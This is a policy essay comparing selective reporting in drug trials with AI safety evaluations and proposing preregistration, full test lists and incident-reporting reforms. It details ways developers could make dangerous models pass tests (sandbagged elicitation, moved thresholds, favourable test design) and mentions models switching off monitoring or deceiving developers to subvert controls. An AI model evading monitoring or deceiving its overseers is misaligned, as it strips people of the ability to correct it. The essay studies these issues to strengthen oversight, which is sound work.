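Outcome switching in one notorious trial may have affected how doctors treated children. In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine on 275 young people with depression. A 2001 article presented the drug as safe and effective for them. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an account of industry ghostwriting, reports that a medical communications company drafted the article and that SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors who prescribed the drug for this unapproved use.

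According to MDedge's *paroxetine found neither safe nor effective adolescent depression*, earlier critics found that an article on a trial of paroxetine for adolescent depression had introduced new outcome measures, blurred the line between primary and secondary ones, and played down a primary outcome on which the drug had not done significantly better. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud over its handling of the trial data. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that a later team reanalysed the trial, using the original case forms for about a third of the participants, and found evidence of neither efficacy nor safety. Some events that the team considered suicidality had been recorded as "mood lability".

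Readers could not have discovered any of this from the 2001 article. Uncovering it required the plan, the underlying records and, for the ghostwriting, documents from a lawsuit. A single scandal is little evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows what an investigator would need to see.

### Did registration change the results?

If researchers had been picking favourable outcomes, trials should have found benefits less often once registration made researchers commit to an outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found such a change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published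 later.

Registration is a plausible cause of the fall in success rates, but the study is weaker evidence for that cause than for the fall itself. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which left new treatments less room to do better. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had compared drugs with stronger alternatives or had different industry backing, and neither explained the fall. But they could not easily separate registration from everything else that changed in cardiology over four decades. Their dividing line also comes five years before the editors' rule, so some of the later trials must have started before the rule existed.

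Recent reviews show that researchers still switch outcomes in registered trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a 2017 analysis that found switching in 39 of 216 cancer trials. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) examined 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Researchers had registered only 13 of them in advance, and only 4 of the 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registration.

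Some of the changes are now made in the register itself. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) followed 122 drug trials from their first registry entry to publication. It counted 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first entry and the last, and only 9 between the last entry and the article. A reader who compared the article with only the latest entry would have found just those 9. Many of the changes were probably sensible, because doctors were still learning about a new disease, but a reader needs the earlier versions to judge that. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) used the American register's record of past versions to compare the earliest and latest entries for 54 trials, which would be nearly impossible with a register that overwrites old entries.

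### What an AI developer can choose

AI developers have more of these choices than drug companies do, and can often run another test in an afternoon. The table applies five of these choices to the virology test.

| Choice | A change that makes the model look safer |
|---|---|
| **Benchmark** | Report a different set of questions, on which the model did worse |
| **Model version** | Report the version that refuses dangerous questions, and leave out the one that answers them |
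| **Elicitation** | Report one attempt per question instead of ten |
| **Pass mark** | Raise the threshold from 84 to 90 |
| **Comparison group** | Compare the model with leading virologists instead of graduate students |

Drug companies usually want their product to score high. An AI developer wants high scores on tests that attract customers but low scores on tests of danger, so on the latter it has an incentive to report the model's weakest attempt. For example, suppose a model could answer 72% of all possible virology questions, and stronger safeguards were required at a score of 84 out of 120. The model would average about 86 on random sets of 120 questions, so it should get the safeguards, but by luck it would score below 84 on a little over a quarter of the sets. If the developer tried five separate sets and reported only the lowest score, the model would appear to fall short about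 80% of the time.

A developer could keep a reported score below the threshold without discarding any results, by improving its elicitation while the score was low and stopping as it neared the threshold. This could happen without anyone intending anything improper, because staff always have a release date to meet and other work to do.

The state laws offer only partial protection. A large developer has thirty days to publish a change to its framework, so it could raise its threshold to 90 after its model scores 86, release the model, and publish the new threshold with a justification four weeks later. The transparency report should reveal the results in the meantime, but only in summary. The laws do not require the framework to fix the questions, the number of attempts or the model version in advance, so a developer could change any of these instead of the threshold.

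### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented AI case is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank models, and companies advertise high rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the site and published only the scores they wanted. Meta tested at least 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10.

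Publishing the best of many scores inflates it even if the variants are identical, because some copies are luckier with their voters than others. The expected gain depends on the number of copies and on how far a score typically strays from its true value by chance, its standard deviation. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the gains are:

| Identical copies tested | Expected gain if the standard deviation is 5 points | If it is 10 points |
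|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. They also ran a simulation, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

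The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They also denied favouring large companies, and pointed out that Cohere, where several of the paper's researchers worked, had tested nine unreleased models itself. The researchers had disclosed that Cohere competes on the site and said it had submitted private variants only for their experiment.

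Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from treating luck and real differences between variants as the same thing. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates them. If a company tries ten versions and releases the one people truly prefer, its score rises because its model is better, and a ranking should reward that. LMArena's 11-point figure estimates the effect of luck alone, and it matches the last row of the table at a standard deviation of 5. The 100 points in the simulation would require variants that differ much more, and many of those differences would be real.

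The operators are right about this, and their figure is the better estimate of the effect of luck alone. But it does not fully answer the complaint, because eleven points can still move a model past several rivals, and companies that test only one version do not get this advantage. A real difference is also worth reporting only if customers receive the version that earned the score. Meta's public score came from a version of Llama 4 that it had customized to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer.

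Outsiders cannot correct for hidden variants by arithmetic alone. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examine how many private attempts a company could make before luck became a reasonable explanation for its published lead. The answer depends on how alike the variants are, since near-copies tend to make the same mistakes and give the company fewer independent chances. In their examples, 27 related variants amount to between 5 and 19 independent attempts. A reader therefore needs the number of variants and all of their scores. On a separate ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads over the next model were too small to mean much even without any selection.

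Since then, the site has changed some of its rules, and it has kept a public log of changes to its methods since July 2025. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, a privately tested model gets only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive after its release. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules.

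Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, because a lucky score tends to fall when new people vote. Developers could do the same in safety testing by choosing their final model and then testing it on questions they had not used to choose it. But Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every score permanently. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately.

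### A truthful test that passes dangerous models

Even if a developer announces one test, runs it once and reports the result honestly to a regulator who understands exactly how the test works, it can still design the test in its own favour. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in a 2011 economics paper on persuasion, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run before facing a rational judge.

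The same reasoning applies to 200 new AI models, of which 100 are dangerous. Nobody can tell which by looking. The regulator will intervene against any model it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being dangerous, so with no test it would intervene against all 200. A perfect test would clear the 100 safe models, but the developers would like more than 100 cleared.

They can do so with a test that passes every safe model and also misses a quarter of the dangerous ones. It passes 125 models, or 62.5%. Of these, 25 are dangerous, which is exactly 20%, so the regulator does not intervene. If the test missed any more dangerous models, a pass would no longer reassure the regulator and the developers would gain nothing. In general, the largest share of models that can pass is:

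(1 − chance of danger before testing) ÷ (1 − highest chance the regulator will accept)

With 50% and 20%, this is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. A stricter regulator who accepted only 5% would let through at most 52.6%.

The regulator gets no benefit from this test. Its 20% limit means that it considers a missed danger four times as bad as a needless intervention. The test prevents 100 needless interventions but causes the regulator to miss 25 dangerous models, which it considers equally bad. All the benefit goes to the developers, though nobody has lied and the test would look good in a system card because it catches three quarters of the dangerous models with no false alarms.

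If developers could secretly run the test twice and report the better result, about 44 of the 100 dangerous models would pass, assuming the two runs were independent. The share of passing models that are dangerous would rise to 30%, and a regulator who knew this would intervene. A rule against changing the plan would prevent the second run, but it wouldn't fix the weakness of the original test, because the developer would have announced that test in advance and kept to it.

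Unlike in the example, developers rarely know how many dangerous models their own tests miss, but they do know which choices make a test easier to pass. A regulator could set minimum requirements for the choices that matter most, such as ten attempts per question and the use of a version of the model that does not refuse. If these requirements raised the share of dangerous models caught from 75% to 95%, only 5 of the 105 passing models would be dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives independent evaluators the similar job of judging whether a test's design can support the developer's claim at all.

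### Registering the test plan

Registering an evaluation plan would serve the same purpose for an AI test as registration does for a drug trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends recording the kinds of harm, how test cases are chosen, the decision rule and the lowest failure rate the test could detect. For example, if a model gives no harmful answer to 300 random prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, which could still mean thousands of harmful answers in a million such requests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which is about academic research, also recommends recording the exact model and prompts, and says reviewers should ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

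For the virology test, a plan could be short:

> We registered this plan on 3 March, before the first test. We will use the 120 questions in set B, which an outside laboratory holds. We will test the version we intend to release and a version trained not to refuse, with web search and ten attempts per question. If either version answers 84 or more correctly, we will add the stronger safeguards before release. We will report every run.

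AI researchers rarely work this way, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the field's publishing venues do not require it. The STREAM standard gives full credit for one criterion only if a report states whether the developer had registered its interpretation of the results, publicly or with a credible third party. Most AI tests also lack a second set of results to compare. *Evaluation Cards* found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations in its collection.

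Some plans have to stay secret for a while, because a published list of questions could end up in the model's training data or help an attacker. A cryptographic commitment solves most of this problem. The developer adds some random text to its plan and runs the file through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any document into a short string of characters. It publishes only the string, and nobody can recover the plan from it. Once the developer releases the plan and the random text, anyone can repeat the calculation. If the developer has changed even one character, the strings will not match.

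The calculation takes almost no effort, but a developer could still commit to ten plans and reveal only the one that suited the results. It could also run the test first and write the plan afterwards, as the 14% of researchers in Mathieu's sample did when they registered trials that had already finished. A rule would therefore have to require one numbered plan per test and a date by which the developer must reveal it, at least to the regulator. The surest way to prove the plan came first is for someone else to hold the test questions and release them only after receiving the plan.

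Plans will still change, and the rule should make changes easy to declare. A good declaration gives the date, the reason, whether anyone had seen the results, and the score under both versions:

> On 20 April, after seeing the results, we removed six questions because the answer key was wrong. The model scored 85 out of 120 with them and 79 out of 114 without them. Our threshold is 70%.

A reader would notice that the change took the model from just above the threshold to just below it. That is suspicious, but the answer key may have been wrong, and a biologist could check six questions in a morning. Without the declaration, nobody would know to check them.

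### When testing changes too quickly to plan

Models and test methods keep changing, so developers can fairly object that a rule holding them to last month's test plan would make them understate the danger.

A plan can cover models that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study whose team tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026, including a rule for which future models would qualify. The team later ran the protocol on six models released after that date and treated only the first as the confirmatory test. A developer could similarly register a rule such as "the best-performing prompt we know of on the day of the test" without knowing what the prompt will be. However, a week-long simulated cyberattack would be harder to specify than this academic study, which had a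 settled procedure.

Registration can also remain useful after many amendments. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) records 147 amendments in a single study of how testing choices alter rankings. The study kept every negative result, and four faulty runs were stopped and redone. Ordinary readers will not go through 147 amendments, so a system card would need to identify those that affected a conclusion about danger, and an official or outside evaluator would need access to the rest.

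The rule could be stricter for changes that might make a model look safer. If a developer finds a stronger way to draw out a dangerous ability, it should be free to use it at once and declare it afterwards, because the change can only make the model look more dangerous. But if it wants to drop questions, cut attempts or raise the threshold, it should also have to report the result under the original plan. This keeps the plan as a minimum and lets testing improve. Running the old test as well takes some computing time, and if it is occasionally impossible because a tool no longer works, the developer can say so.

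Registration also takes staff time. *Reproducibility* cites a survey of researchers who said that it could add stress and lengthen their projects, although they recommended it overall. A developer that runs hundreds of internal experiments a week could not register them all, and most have no bearing on safety. The duty to register could apply only to tests that a developer uses to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. Engineers could then experiment freely, as long as the final decision rested on a test they had described before they knew the score.

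## Tests that are not run, not reported or reported late

Registering a test plan helps only with the tests a developer registers. Suppose a system card doesn't mention virology. The developer may have run the test and withheld the score, or it may plan to publish the score in two months. It may also have chosen not to run the test because the law would have required it to publish the result. Readers can't tell from the card which of these happened, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, heavier penalties for withholding scores give a developer a reason not to run the tests.

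### Results that companies withheld

Outsiders can rarely count unpublished results. Antidepressant trials are an exception, because drug companies had to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results that they did not have to publish. A company seeking approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to rely on with the FDA, fix the methods in advance, and later submit the results and raw data. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched for journal articles matching 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the FDA's reviews.

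| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful in print, whereas the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). Articles recast eleven trials as positive, and for nine of these the article left out the planned main result.

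The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues measured effect size, the gap between the average patient on the drug and the average patient on a placebo, in standard deviations. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% higher. For individual drugs, the difference ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs did beat the placebo overall, but the missing trials led doctors to overestimate how well they worked.

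Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. An AI developer publishes its own system cards, so rejection by a journal could not explain why a test is missing from one.

The FDA had the full record, but doctors were still misled. For the eight older drugs, the researchers got the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. Nobody could repeat the study with the incident reports and internal-use summaries that AI developers file with the states, because the state laws exempt both from public records requests.

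Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of the negative trials of older drugs. Six of the other eight were never published, and two appeared only in a joint article, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and reached a positive result. The inflation of effect size fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and to about zero when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

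All eight badly reported trials were of two of the four drugs. The other two drugs, both approved in 2013, had none. Compulsory registration and results posting probably helped, but antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, including from the 2008 study. Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without the new rules.

### Results posted late

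The 2007 law on trial registration requires many sponsors to post their results on the public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within one year of the last patient's final check on the main outcome. For a decade, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered. A federal rule settled the question in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial whose results were due by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% at all. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. Companies met the deadline more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The US government did worst, reporting 31% of its trials on time.

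Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report results than those with few. This suggests that disorganisation caused some of the delay, since a small hospital department may have nobody assigned to post results. Frontier developers are large companies with legal departments, so they would have less excuse.

The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, and found no sign that it had fined anyone. An FDA official told them that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance. Campaigners later petitioned the agency to impose fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

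In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the duty to report results still had none on the register. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers the month before. The campaign group TranspariMED noted that for most of the institutions, this would have been the first time they had heard from the FDA about the duty. By then the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists the eight notices and shows no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

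Sponsors reported results for nearly two thirds of clinical trials even though nobody enforced the deadline, so the duty to report was still useful. But anyone could count the unreported trials only because sponsors had registered them beforehand. There is no public list of the tests an AI developer has begun, so nobody could calculate a similar percentage for AI tests.

Delay also reduces a report's usefulness more in AI than in medicine. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so a result that arrives two months late is still useful for most of that time. A frontier developer may replace its model within months, and a late report would then describe a product that few people use.

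### Disclosure can discourage testing

Publishing a bad result hurts a firm, so a firm that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this argument formally in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. At first, neither the firm nor its customers know how risky its product is. The firm can pay to find out, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Under voluntary disclosure, as in Dye's model, a firm with bad news can stay silent and look like one that never tested. Compulsory disclosure removes that protection, which makes testing less valuable to firms.

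As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 developers each have one model, which is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A developer earns $100 million if customers know its model is safe, $36 million if they know it is dangerous, and $64 million if they know nobody has tested it. Tests are always accurate, but their cost differs by developer, ranging evenly from nothing to $40 million.

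If developers must disclose every result, testing yields either $100 million or $36 million with equal probability, an average of $68 million. That is only $4 million more than not testing yields, so only the ten developers with the cheapest tests run them.

If disclosure is voluntary, 62 developers test, and the 31 with good results publish them. The 31 with bad results publish nothing, and neither do the 38 that did not test. Customers know that about 72% of the models without published results are dangerous, so a developer that publishes nothing earns about $50 million. A test has an even chance of raising that to $100 million and otherwise changes nothing, so it is worth about $25 million, and the 62 developers that test are those whose test costs less than that.

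The table also includes two other rules. In the third row, the law treats any untested model as dangerous and requires the same safeguards, so a developer that doesn't test also earns $36 million. A test is then worth $32 million.

| Rule | Developers that test | Models shown to be safe | Models shown to be dangerous | Dangerous models that only the developer knows about | Total cost of testing |
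|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 62 | 31 | 0 | 31 | $770 million |
| Compulsory disclosure | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | $20 million |
| Compulsory disclosure; untested models treated as dangerous | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 | $1.3 billion |
| Compulsory testing and disclosure | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | $2 billion |

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better if customers gain more from the extra good news than they lose from the hidden bad news, and if the extra tests aren't too expensive. Those conditions could easily hold for a kitchen appliance, but they are much less likely to hold for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the people at risk are mostly not customers and would gain little from learning that some other model is safe. However, the 31 developers with secret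 bad news might quietly add safeguards, a benefit that the basic model leaves out.

Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), is more favourable to disclosure laws. It finds that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information, and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Only buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, since an oil company would hardly survey a farmer's land if it had to announce any oil before making an offer. A frontier developer is a seller, so this result supports a duty to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome if sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. Developers do know more before testing a model, since they have seen the training data and the previous model's scores.

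The discouraging effect disappears or shrinks under several conditions:

- **The law requires the test.** Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, it should also require firms to disclose the results.
- **The firm pays for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless.** Customers can then expect compensation, and the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference. This gives little comfort about AI catastrophes, because a developer can't pay out more than it owns and nobody can compensate the dead.
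- **The developer needs the result anyway.** A test of hacking skill also shows how well a model can find bugs for paying customers, so developers will run it under any rule. They have less commercial use for a test of whether a model would sabotage safety research.
- **Not testing looks bad.** In the example, customers treat an untested model as average. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have some idea of their own risk beforehand, customers should think worse of those that decline to test.

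The size of the effect among frontier developers is unknown. Still, a duty to publish results is risky on its own, and the example suggests pairing it with a duty to test or a penalty for not testing a model.

### Hospitals that chose healthier patients

A party being measured can also keep producing results but change which cases go into them. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication began. Bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, sicker patients were worse off, and spending on care rose.

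The published rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that the adjustment leaves out, and can avoid a risky operation without breaking any rule. The report cards did improve the match between patients and hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues judged that they had done harm overall, at least in the short run.

An AI developer can skip the tests it expects its model to fail, much as a hospital can turn away high-risk surgical patients. The hospital would gain less from doing so if it had to report deaths among everyone it admitted with a heart attack, including those it did not operate on. Similarly, a developer would gain less from choosing tests selectively if it had to account for every model and every kind of danger.

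### Late and missing system cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

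Each company had broken with a practice the industry had promised to follow, but no American law then required a report. Since January 2026 California has required one at or before release, so a three-week delay would now be illegal for a frontier model. A developer could still use the explanations that Google and OpenAI gave, because California does not count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview open to every subscriber hardly fits that description, but a three-month trial with fifty business customers might. The law could close most of this loophole by setting a limit, such as one hundred outside users or thirty days, beyond which any trial counts as a release.

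Google's case also shows that outsiders can know of tests without seeing the results. More often they don't know what is missing. *Evaluation Cards* notes that developers report an inconsistent set of tests, which makes the gaps very hard to define. Readers also need a second set of results to see whether scores disagree. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, though some of that difference will come from honest variation in testing conditions.

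If a developer never releases a model, there may be no public record of it. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that developers will often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. California's duty to publish a report begins at release, so a model can harm an outside company before the public has any document about it.

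### Why release is a poor deadline

Developers time model releases mainly around customers and competitors. If the safety report is due on release day, testers get only the time left between the end of training and the launch. Each extra week of testing delays revenue, and a shorter test produces a report that satisfies the law just as well. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with several months in the past. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient.

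METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, has argued for reporting at regular intervals rather than at each launch. In Arnold and Llerena's summary, this saves time and removes the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. It also suits internal models, which have no release date. A developer could run one thorough assessment covering several similar models and finish it when the testers were ready.

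California, New York and Illinois already require periodic summaries of internal-use assessments, but the duty covers only assessments that the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment triggers the duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all. These statutes therefore raise the problem that Polinsky and Shavell describe. A developer that assessed nothing in a quarter would have nothing to summarize, although it might be breaking its own framework.

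Periodic reports also have a serious weakness, because they can arrive long after a release. With a three-month cycle, the public would wait six and a half weeks on average for the report on a model released at a random time, and a developer could stretch the wait to thirteen weeks by choosing its release date. The two kinds of deadline work better together. At release, the developer would publish the results it had, with a list of unfinished tests and a completion date for each. The next quarterly report would give the remaining results and cover the internal models.

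Drug regulation offers mixed evidence on whether firms finish tests after a launch. The FDA lets companies carry out some studies after approval so that products reach patients sooner. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of these studies were behind schedule or overdue. However, *Study*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes research in which companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. Both can be true, since a company may finish a study years late. AI developers that miss a test date should therefore face an automatic penalty. They could have to treat the model as dangerous and apply the stronger safeguards until they report the result. Some safe models would be restricted needlessly for a while, but only if their developers missed dates they had set themselves.

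### Required tests, full lists and denominators

The most direct way to address missing tests is to require a minimum set. It might include one test each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, run under conditions the regulator sets. Every large developer would run these tests on each frontier model it released or used widely inside the company. Developers would then gain nothing by staying ignorant of those dangers, and readers could compare models.

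Required tests leave gaps, as older safety rules show. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but don't have to test them for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic the smoke is. An AI regulator would also overlook things, and would have to replace its tests often because developers would learn to pass them and newer models would make them outdated. It would need technical staff and a budget to investigate new questions. The tests would use developers' computing power and sometimes delay launches.

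A full list of tests begun deals with withheld and delayed results. For the imaginary developer in the virology example, part of the list might look like this:

| Test | Version of the model | Begun | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 virology questions | The one for release | 3 March | 78 correct; threshold 84 |
| 120 virology questions | Trained not to refuse | 5 March | 91 correct; threshold 84 |
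| Simulated cyberattack | The one for release | 9 March | Stopped after two days because a server failed; new result due 2 April |
| Sabotage of safety research | None | Not begun | No suitable test yet; an outside laboratory will supply one by June |

A system card that contained only the first row would be accurate but would omit the most important result. Requiring a list of all tests makes that harder, because a list without the second row would be false, while a summary without it might be defended as a matter of judgement. Each test has to be listed on the day it begins. If developers listed tests only after finishing them, they could abandon any that were going badly without reporting them.

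Testing software can record each run as it starts, so most of the list would take little work. Asking staff to fill it in by hand would be a mistake. *Evaluation Cards* notes that new forms duplicate the work of writing system cards, and that developers have not widely adopted such documentation. Deciding what counts as a test is harder. The list could cover every scored run of a dangerous-capability test, with the full log going to the regulator and a shorter version to the public. Some developers would respond by doing more informal testing without scores, but a required minimum would limit how much they could gain from this.

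The developer's lawyers would also worry, with reason, that a plaintiff could use the list in court. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. That would suit early warnings from internal tests, but not the results for a released model, because customers need to know which model they are using.

Developers also need to report how many tests they ran. Suppose one developer reports six cases in which its model tried to switch off monitoring during tests, and another reports two. Judged by these counts, the first model looks three times as bad. But if the first developer ran 6,000 test sessions and the second only 200, the rates are 0.1% and 1%, and the second model looks ten times as bad. Publishing only the counts would make developers look worse for testing more, which would also discourage testing. The number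 of sessions also shows how uncertain a rate is. With two cases in 200 sessions, the second model's true rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

A developer could lower its reported failure rate by adding thousands of sessions in which nothing was likely to go wrong, so it should report the number of failures and the total number of sessions separately for each type of test. Totals for public use, such as hours or conversations, are more sensitive because they would help competitors estimate the developer's sales. Publishing a range, such as 10 to 20 million conversations, would protect most of that information and still let readers tell a rare failure from a common one.

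## Which events count as reportable incidents

A reporting law has a trigger, the condition that determines which events a developer must report. Suppose a model under test gets into a supplier's payroll server, reads some files and stops. A harm trigger requires a report only if somebody suffers harm, so this event would probably go unreported. A judgement trigger requires a report only if the developer considers the event serious, so it might be reported. A trigger based on observable fact, such as a model entering a computer that its developer had not approved, would require a report.

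### How firms avoid each kind of trigger

Harm triggers are easy to defend politically, because hardly anyone thinks a developer should keep quiet about a death. They also produce few reports. But the report comes too late to prevent the harm, and the developer may never learn of it, since a duty that begins with known harm gives the developer no reason to find out. If a criminal uses a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer can truthfully say it doesn't know whose model the criminal used.

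Securities law relies on judgement. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A test like this can cover events that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. But the firm applies it first, in private, and has an interest in the answer. It could decide that a payroll break-in was minor, or take three weeks to decide. An official who disagreed would have to show that the firm had been unreasonable.

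An engineer can usually tell from the logs whether a model entered an unapproved computer, and an auditor can check the answer. The developer could still avoid a reporting trigger based on such a fact by approving a very long list of computers in advance, or by keeping poor logs. If the trigger contains a number, the developer can try to stay just below it. Legislators also have to think of the triggering facts beforehand, and they will miss some.

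### The shared definition of a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and Arnold and Llerena found that the three laws define the term identically. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's definition, which has four categories.

| Event | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury results |
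| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | It does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The catastrophe category has the highest bar. The risk must threaten more than fifty people or a billion dollars of property in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

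If a model carried out ten separate cyberattacks that each destroyed $200 million of property and hurt nobody, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold.

Theft of model weights or loss of control is reportable if it causes bodily injury to even one person. But the statute doesn't define loss of control, so a developer whose agent ignored instructions for six hours could argue that it never lost control because its engineers could have switched the agent off at any time.

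Only the deception category requires no actual harm, and it has more conditions than any other. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer or an outside tester doesn't count. The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques", and Arnold and Llerena note that deception is hard to pin down if it depends on what an AI agent intended. The law's only early warning also depends on the developer's judgement of whether the event showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, which may require a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require a developer to have this information before reporting, because a report should produce it.

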